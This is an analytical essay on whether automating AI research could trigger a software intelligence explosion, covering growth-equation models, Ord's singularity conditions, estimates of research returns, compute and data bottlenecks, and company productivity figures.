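In a software-driven explosion, *C* stays fixed, so everything in front of *A* is constant and the equation is the power law again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The growing workforce adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty subtracts β.

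The exponent *p* is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also when *r* is above 1. An estimate of *r* alone therefore shows whether progress accelerates but not how sharply, because the same *r* can go with different values of *p*. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.5. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, *r* is still 2, but *p* is only 1.1. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, *A* goes to infinity after about 20 months in the first case and about seven and a half years in the second.

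*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives two cases with no duplicated effort, so λ is 1 in both. If every doubling of efficiency takes one and a half times as much work as the last, β is about 0.58 and *p* is about 1.42. If the first doubling takes two months, the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. If the work triples with each doubling, β is about 1.58 and *p* is about 0.42, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

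A lot depends on the substitution L = CA, which leaves out human researchers and assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the effective workforce. The second assumption is reasonable if *A* measures how efficiently the models run. If *A* measures how efficiently developers can train them, a higher *A* means smarter AI researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to *A* "potentially questionable".

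Experiments also need computing power. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) splits the research input between AI labour, which grows with *A*, and computing power for experiments, which stays fixed. This multiplies λ by labour's share. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. If labour is the only input, *p* is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If labour's share is a half, *p* is 0.8 and progress slows, even though ideas are no harder to find and researchers duplicate no more work.

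Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test, which also works while humans still do part of the research. They add up all the ways a 1% rise in *A* speeds up further improvement. If the total effect is more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. The strength of each effect can change over time, so a company could pass the test one year and fail it the next because some input has run short. They think this acceleration is likely to end at some point but would still be notable.

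### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Ord's first correction is that nothing forces the feedback to follow a power of *A*. Replace kA^p with any function, so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth eventually outruns every exponential curve if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. A singularity requires more than this. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

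∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

and there is a singularity only if this total is finite. With a power law, both conditions hold for every *p* above 1, so the distinction never comes up.

They differ if f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which has no upper limit, so growth is faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so A is still finite at any given time. The solution is A₀^(e^t), a "double exponential", in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, a number that starts at 10 and doubles its count of zeros every year goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after ten years is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros.

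Ord suggests how this could happen. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total because they learn a little from each other, their combined contribution is A log A. Kurzweil preferred the same equation in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the case is narrow, since a little duplicated effort or a slight increase in difficulty would spoil it. His second correction applies much more widely.

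### Generation time and Ord's theorem

In a differential equation, every tiny improvement feeds back immediately, but in reality developers have to finish an improved model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time.

If dA/dt = A² and *A* starts at 1, *A* goes to infinity after one year. If improvements instead feed back only once a year, and each turn adds A², the series is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over 3 million. It grows faster than any exponential, but *A* is always finite because only a finite number of turns happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. *A* also stays finite if the turns get shorter but can't go below some minimum length.

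So a singularity needs generation times that shrink towards zero, and shrink quickly enough. Let T_n be the length of the *n*th turn and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. Ord's Singularity Theorem is:

A(t) has a singularity if and only if Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n = ∞

Infinitely many turns must fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, and the improvements must add up without limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition. If the turns take infinitely long in total, only finitely many of them happen by any given date. If the improvements have a finite total, *A* can never rise by more than that total. If both conditions hold, *A* passes every level before a fixed date.

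Turns of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take one year in total, so they meet the Zeno condition. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they do not meet the condition because their total has no limit. The first million take about 14 years. The size of each improvement matters little, since the improvements can get smaller each time as long as they add up without limit.

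Ord compares two extreme processes to show how sharp the conditions for a singularity are. Both start with *A* at 1. In the first, the *n*th turn takes 1/n years and multiplies *A* by 2^A. After four turns, or just over two years, *A* has 620 digits, but the process never reaches a singularity. In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to *A*. This process reaches a singularity after about a hundred years, but *A* is only about 3 after two years and about 70 after fifty. For anyone planning for the next few decades, the process without a singularity is far more alarming.

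Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. In the series that went from 1,806 to over 3 million in a single turn, *A* doubled about every five weeks on average during that year, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero even though each generation still takes a year. A doubling time that falls towards zero means that growth is faster than exponential, but not necessarily that it is singular.

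### Solomonoff's model and a three-month floor

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models what would happen once AI could do the work of computer scientists. Ord's simplified version is a speed explosion, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4, infinitely many doublings happen within four years. The model meets both of Ord's conditions.

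In Jones's terms, λ is 1 and β is 0, so *p* is 2. These values assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that ideas never get harder to find. The second assumption is very generous for computer chips, since each doubling came to need far more research.

Solomonoff's original equations also include spending. They assume that human scientists alone halve the cost of computing every four years, and that a fixed annual budget buys AI scientists who speed this up. If, at the starting price, one year's budget buys AI equal to the whole community of computer scientists, the model goes to infinity in under five years. With a tenth of the budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff himself thought "infinity is a bit high" and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in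 the 11 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because someone has to manufacture a chip or train a model.

| Year | Doubling every two years | Each doubling takes half as long | The same, with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
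| 10 | 32 | – | about 540 million |

The floor removes the singularity, but by year 4 computers still reach the speed they would have had in year 10 at the original pace. By year 10, they are about 17 million times faster than that.

Rising growth rates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Capability is then about 310 times its starting level after one year and about 80 million times after two, but it is finite on every date because each month multiplies it by a finite amount. A forecaster who fitted the power law to the first two figures would wrongly expect it to become infinite about a month after the second.

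### How short a turn can get

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, and improving training methods takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But fast loops like this one improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts also change.

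The obvious obstacle to a software-driven explosion is that training runs take about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a developer can use an efficiency gain to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Suppose software must double five times before software research goes twice as fast. A sixth doubling can then be used to halve the training time, so that the whole cycle is twice as fast. The need to retrain would then make acceleration only about 20% slower. The delay is much longer if full automation comes suddenly, while a training run still takes 100 days. In a simple spreadsheet model of that case, software goes to infinity after about 16 months instead of 5.

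This is a good answer to the claim that retraining would prevent any explosion. It doesn't make singular growth plausible, because the training time would have to keep halving forever. Six halvings would cut three months to about a day and a half, which might be possible, but another twenty would cut it to about a tenth of a second.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds another weakness in the standard model. In Jones's equation, L^λ has no upper limit, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence. He therefore adds a limit on how many researchers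 can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating research improve.

If those tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which case applies to AI research. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can share code and results without years of education. Trammell still expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's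 work.

### Ord's phases and ceilings

If generation times have a floor, and each turn improves *A* by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off. (If each turn adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the third phase is a straight line.)

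The ceiling could be at very different heights. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. The next highest is the most intelligence that one solar system's resources can support. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may all have much lower limits. Progress could stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion would produce something close to perfectly rational, or that all explosions would end at the same level.

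Acceleration can end long before progress does. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation before it reaches a ceiling, and that *r* falls by a fixed amount with each doubling until it is 0 at that ceiling. With the lowest ceiling and their median starting value of 1.2, *r* drops below 1 after the first factor of ten, and progress slows over the other five. They admit that their way of lowering *r* is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative.

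### What a record of growth can show

The last two columns of the Solomonoff table are identical until year 3.75, so even perfect measurements of every doubling up to then could not show whether the next would take an eighth of a year or a quarter. The same problem arises with any finite record, because both of Ord's conditions concern the whole infinite series, and later turns could speed up or slow down. Finite data therefore cannot prove that growth is or isn't singular without an assumption about the form of the equation.

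Even if the power law is correct, the data have to be extremely precise to show whether *A* becomes infinite in a finite time when *p* is close to 1. If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, *A* reaches 2.70 after a year if *p* is 0.99 and 2.73 if *p* is 1.01. The first curve stays finite at all times, while the second goes to infinity as it approaches year 100. No measure of AI capability is accurate enough to tell the two curves apart after a year.

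Ord still counts a measured *p* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a *p* below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at whether *p* is rising or falling, and at how far and how fast generation times can shrink. He therefore suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long their training cycles take. This seems sensible, because training time is much easier to measure than intelligence.

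### What the choice of model changes for the threat

Some economic models give a date for the singularity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere in the economy produce a singularity within six years. After Ord's correction, such a result is better read as a forecast of very rapid growth than as a date for infinite growth. Ord's argument makes singular growth less likely, but it gives little reason to worry less about the years before that date.

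A plateau far above human level could be as dangerous as a true singularity if AI reached it quickly. Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe what a millionfold improvement, the lowest ceiling they consider, might mean. A company might start with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. It might end with 30 million superintelligent systems that think 120 times as fast as people.

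Ord points out that a single tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers as a change in the shape of the curve, even with no acceleration afterwards. On the other hand, growth that followed a singular curve but hit a low ceiling after a few doublings might do little harm. To judge the threat, it is more useful to know how high AI capability rises and how many months that takes than whether the equation has a singularity. The height is especially uncertain. Davidson and Houlden's highest estimate of the ceiling is ten billion times their lowest, and they say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

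## Estimating whether the feedback loop is strong enough

If AI does all of the research, progress accelerates when *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Central estimates of *r* from the history of AI are somewhat above 1. But the data are poor, they come from years when the supply of chips was growing fast, and AI does not yet do all of the research. Economists who have tried to measure today's loop find it too weak to sustain itself, though they disagree about how far it falls short.

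### Progress compared with research effort

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected efficiency figures from several fields. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It doubled every four to six months in language translation, every four months in the game of Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, although these analyses were rougher and covered shorter periods. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. For both training and running,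 Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of six months, roughly midway between these two figures. They compared this with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that efficiency is probably growing faster than research effort.

These fields may not be typical, since people tend to study efficiency where there has been some progress. Eth and Davidson also cite an analysis of algorithms of all kinds, which found that nearly half of algorithm families had barely improved over several decades when used on large amounts of data. About a quarter had doubled their efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled it faster. Language models are in the fastest group, but a different approach to AI might not be.

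In the 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measure research effort by the number of different people who have published papers in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are very wide. One runs from 0.727 to 2.094, another from 0.380 to 2.708, and the third from 1.069 to 3.212. At the ends of the widest interval, doubling research effort might bring only about 0.38 doublings in efficiency, or as many as 2.7. Only the third interval lies wholly above 1, so the data for the other two fields are compatible with both an explosion and progress that fades out.

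### What could bias the estimates

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort, because it misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas turn out to be useful and company researchers who publish nothing. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses academics. If the number of people left out grew at the same rate as the number counted, leaving them out would not change the estimate of *r*. If it grew faster, the estimate is too high, and if it grew more slowly, the estimate is too low.

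Growth in computing power is a more serious problem. Suppose a field doubles both its researchers and its chips, and efficiency doubles as a result. Someone who counts only the researchers will get an *r* of 1. If the chips account for half the gain, doubling the researchers alone would produce only half a doubling of efficiency, and *r* would be 0.5. A software-driven explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

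The gains from some improvements also depend on the size of the training run. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big runs and fairly small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If training runs had stopped growing, researchers would have gained less efficiency from the same ideas.

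Other errors could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out post-training and the software that gives the model tools. They also treat a cleverer AI system as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although one brilliant researcher may find something that no number of mediocre researchers would. Chan and colleagues discuss errors in both directions without saying which are larger. The growth of computing seems to be the most important source of error, because every historical estimate comes from a period when chips were becoming far more plentiful.

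### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the Ho and Whitfill estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. The averages over the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies its growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

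For progress to become ten times faster, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how fast software improves training efficiency, and round up to nine doublings:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

This ignores any shortage of computing or data. Even with enough of both, the answer depends heavily on λ − β, which is harder to estimate than *r*. Steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so many pairs fit the same record. Every row of the table uses the same method, the same first doubling, and an *r* of 1.39.

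| λ | β | λ − β | Time until progress is ten times faster | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 17 months | about 360-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 23 months | about 4,000-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 44 months | about 15 million-fold |
| 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.10 | about 5 years | about 10 billion-fold |

The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most economists assume that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which puts λ below 1, and AI researchers may duplicate even more. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff, partly because each extra agent working in parallel adds less. The high value could be noise, or some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from their growing supply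 of chips. Either way, the lower rows of the table deserve at least as much weight as the top one.

The lower rows also require much more room for improvement. The lowest ceiling Davidson and Houlden consider is a millionfold rise in efficiency. A 360-fold rise is well below that, but a ten-billion-fold rise fits under only some of their ceilings. If λ − β is 0.1 and the ceiling is a millionfold, progress would be at most four times as fast as today when the improvements ran out.

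A slower start matters less. If the first doubling takes six months, as Eth and Davidson assume, 17 months becomes 23. It also makes a small difference whether "ten times faster" refers to software progress or to AI progress as a whole. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing. With a fixed stock of chips, making software progress ten times as fast would then make AI progress as a whole only five times as fast as today. For overall progress to be ten times as fast, software progress would have to reach twenty times its present speed, which on the steep curve in the top row would take only about another month.

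An explosion could be much faster than this calculation suggests, because the calculation starts from the pace set by today's thousands of human researchers. A company with fully automated research would have far more researchers from the first day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated around 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

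If λ is 1.40, the equation implies that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast and double efficiency every 12 minutes, which is absurd. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have mostly tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year and that they may fail for enormous research workforces. The 17-month figure therefore illustrates what the central estimates imply and shouldn't be treated as a precise forecast.

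### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration also works while people still do part of the research, so it can show how strong the loop is today. To apply it to real data, they write it as a product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

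The return to research is similar to *r*, except that research effort includes computing as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, because efficiency, staff numbers at leading AI companies and computing for experiments have all roughly tripled each year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past models, tripling training compute was associated with a gain of about seven points on the index, and they assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect. They still don't know how much research effort rises when AI gains one point. It has to rise by at least 15% per point for the whole product to exceed 1.

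To see where the threshold comes from, suppose efficiency triples, which adds about seven points to AI capability. If each point adds 15% to research effort, seven points almost triple it. With a return to research of 1, achieving the next tripling in the same time takes about three times the effort, so the increase is just about enough. If each point adds more than 15%, the next tripling comes sooner.

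To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made software engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9%. At that rate, tripling efficiency would increase research effort less than twofold, and progress would slow unless the company also added people or chips.

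Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and a faster engineer still has to wait for experiments. The true average gain per point is therefore probably below 9%, but that average covers more than a year of rapid change, and recent gains could be larger. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, each recent point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured the gain from one model to the next well enough to rule this out, and the calculation excludes newer models such as Opus 5.5.

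The estimate of the return to research may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate that pretraining algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also cite Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, for an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of software improvement are counted. If research effort only tripled in that year, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so even a 9% gain would be enough. But effort has probably grown faster than that lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

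### Why Naam finds a larger gap

On these figures, the loop would sustain itself if it were somewhat stronger, by a factor of less than two. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would have to be about five to ten times stronger. He still expects AI to keep progressing far faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

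Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the Cunningham model, so the two estimates share a theory of growth. The model can produce either result because AI's contribution to research is very uncertain. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, compared with the fourfold gain at Anthropic.

Another way to estimate the contribution is to look at spending. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, a 1% increase in AI labour should raise total research effort by 1% times AI labour's share of the budget. Older estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues imply that one more point of capability is equivalent to roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of the budget, one point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Outsiders don't know the real share, so the tenth in the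 table is only an example.

| Basis for AI's contribution | Gain in research effort per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain over 16 points | 9% | nearly 2 times |
| Twofold gain over 16 points | 4.4% | 3.5 times |
| 1.4-fold gain over 16 points | 2.1% | 7 times |
| AI labour takes a tenth of the research budget | 1.5–3% | 5–10 times |

The spending method also helps explain how Chan and colleagues can get an explosion from similar inputs. They assume that the effective AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, though they call this assumption questionable. On the Cunningham figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points of capability, which is worth between two and four times as many AI researchers, so the assumption looks reasonable or even a little cautious. The large difference is in AI's share of research effort. Chan and colleagues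 assume full automation and leave out computing for experiments, so AI labour makes up all research effort. The loop is strong enough under that assumption, but five to ten times too weak if AI's share is a tenth.

Naam's estimate is therefore good evidence that progress is not sustaining its own acceleration today, but weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research. The outcome depends on how quickly AI's share of the research rises and whether something else then limits progress.

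### Computing for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of them may have nothing to run their experiments on.

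Economists often model such a shortage with this equation:

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *L* is labour and *K* is computing for experiments, both relative to today's amounts. Rho (ρ) measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. With *K* fixed at 1, research effort can't rise above (½)^(1/ρ), even with unlimited labour. The limit is about 1,000 if ρ is −0.1, 32 if it is −0.2, and 4 if it is −0.5.

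Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case of −0.2, in which unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year of progress would take about 12 days. A tenfold speed-up would need about 800 times as much labour, which a company that could run millions of AI researchers would have. A bottleneck this mild would rule out infinite growth but still allow an explosion, whereas a bottleneck of −0.5 would prevent most of the explosion.

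The value of ρ is therefore very important, but researchers have not been able to settle it. In a 2025 paper, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. Their result depends on what counts as a useful experiment.

A company's research spending can suggest that labour and computing are good or poor substitutes, depending on how large a useful experiment must be. Suppose the company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing while computing gets cheaper. This suggests that it is using chips in place of people, so the two are good substitutes and there is no hard bottleneck. But suppose an experiment is only useful if it is, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest training runs. Those runs have grown four- to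 fivefold each year, much faster than computing has got cheaper, so useful experiments have become more expensive. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something whose price keeps rising probably can't do without it, which suggests that labour and computing are poor substitutes. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

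More efficient algorithms do not solve this problem by themselves. They let a company run an experiment of a given quality on fewer chips, but they also make the full-sized model better. If experiments must improve along with the full-sized model to stay useful, the company can run no more of them than before.

Some evidence suggests that large experiments are necessary. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and check. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out that researchers at OpenAI were using far more AI tokens by November 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of chips could produce this pattern, but so could people spending the extra tokens on planning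 or analysis, so it is weak evidence.

On the other hand, researchers already predict how large models will perform from tests on very small ones. AI might help find better prediction methods, which would make small experiments more useful. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and catch mistakes before wasting a run. The ratio of chips to researchers at AI companies has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which is a reason to doubt strongly negative values of ρ. This evidence is weaker if only experiments near full size count, because companies' capacity to run those has grown much less than their supply of chips.

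Companies can also buy more chips. If better AI brings in more revenue, that revenue can pay for experiments and training, which creates a feedback loop through the economy. This loop is slower than improving software and depends on factories, power supplies and local politics. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

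### Data

A larger research workforce may also run out of material to train its models on. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Human experts can write demonstrations, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills they do not have.

Developers have partly overcome this with post-training on problems whose answers a program can check. AI research suits this method quite well, because an AI agent can quickly test a change to training code. In biology, an agent may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result, which may also be expensive or unreliable.

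Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better-filtered internet text and better problems for post-training. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain, but developers can keep making new problems, and AI can help. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues suggests instead that most algorithmic improvements have the same effect as more data, in which case data may not become a bottleneck.

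A shortage of data seems more likely to make an explosion uneven than to prevent it. If checkable problems are plentiful in programming and mathematics but scarce elsewhere, AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms and only slowly better at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this kind of narrow acceleration. The gains could still spread if, for example, an AI system discovered an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would reduce the shortage of data in every field.

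### Tasks that resist automation

In Thorstad's example, a process can go at most ten times as fast if a tenth of it stays at its old speed. The limit rises to 20 times if only a twentieth does, and to 100 times if only a hundredth does. The limit doubles each time AI takes over half of the remaining human work, so the last few tasks matter a great deal, as does how quickly AI takes them over.

Davidson and colleagues (2026) model this race between automation and bottlenecks for software and hardware research together. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the model shows that sufficiently fast automation in both can cause an explosion even while some tasks remain hard to automate. This refutes the claim that a single such task makes an explosion impossible. But we don't know whether automation will be fast enough, because nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate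 or how much they will slow down the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of the work more than others, which could produce growth spurts. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls by only about half. Progress then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs a model already uses its chips at 50% of their possible efficiency, improving that code can at most double the efficiency.

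Present AI systems show this unevenness. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside companies with the length that forecasters project from benchmarks. The projected tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research contains many tasks without a clear score, and these may remain after AI has taken over the rest. This is a reason to expect full automation to take longer, but not to think it will never come.

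### Long training runs

At the end of the 17-month calculation, efficiency doubles about every two weeks. A training run now takes three months or more. Even if the doublings stopped getting faster at that point, the calculation would require about six of them before a newly started model was ready. Waiting for a model to train does not by itself prevent an explosion, since developers can use efficiency gains to shorten their training runs.

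They can also keep improving an existing model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single improvement in post-training, prompting or tools often raises performance on a particular kind of task as much as training with five times more computing power would, and occasionally as much as 100 times more would. Such improvements can be ready much sooner than a new model. But it is unclear how many of them a company could add to one model before it needed a new one. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much training time would limit an explosion.

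### What only the companies can measure

AI companies could answer many of these questions from their own records. To estimate how fast algorithms improve, outsiders need to know how much computing went into each model, and since 2024 they have mostly had to guess. OpenAI recently published how well 13 of its base models predict text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the data that would help explain why the newest ones improved so quickly. Better algorithms or a bigger training run can improve a model's predictions, but only better algorithms count as software progress.

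Companies also know how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. That figure would help show whether the loop is two times or ten times too weak, and its growth would show how quickly the gap is closing. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to report what share of their technical advances AI produces, which would be more informative than counting lines of code.

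Other questions need experiments, as Ho and Whitfill argue. A company could randomly give some research teams more labour and others more computing, then compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. A much cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams' work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but these managers have experience deciding how to allocate computing.

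Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of this secret. Salvaggio reports that when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors develop similar techniques. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to regulators and outside auditors, who could see such evidence without publishing it. The split of research spending is less sensitive, since a company could publish it as three percentages without describing any technique.

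## Reading the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Outsiders learn how AI affects research at the leading companies mostly from figures the companies choose to publish. Counts of code are very weak evidence about the pace of progress. An eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic is much more informative, and it found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But that doubling could be either a one-off gain or the start of an intelligence explosion.

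### Counting code

AI's share of Anthropic's code rose from over 80% in May 2026 to over 90% in September, according to an October securities filing (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). The filing also put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic had given a second-quarter figure of 8 times for the typical engineer, which it called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

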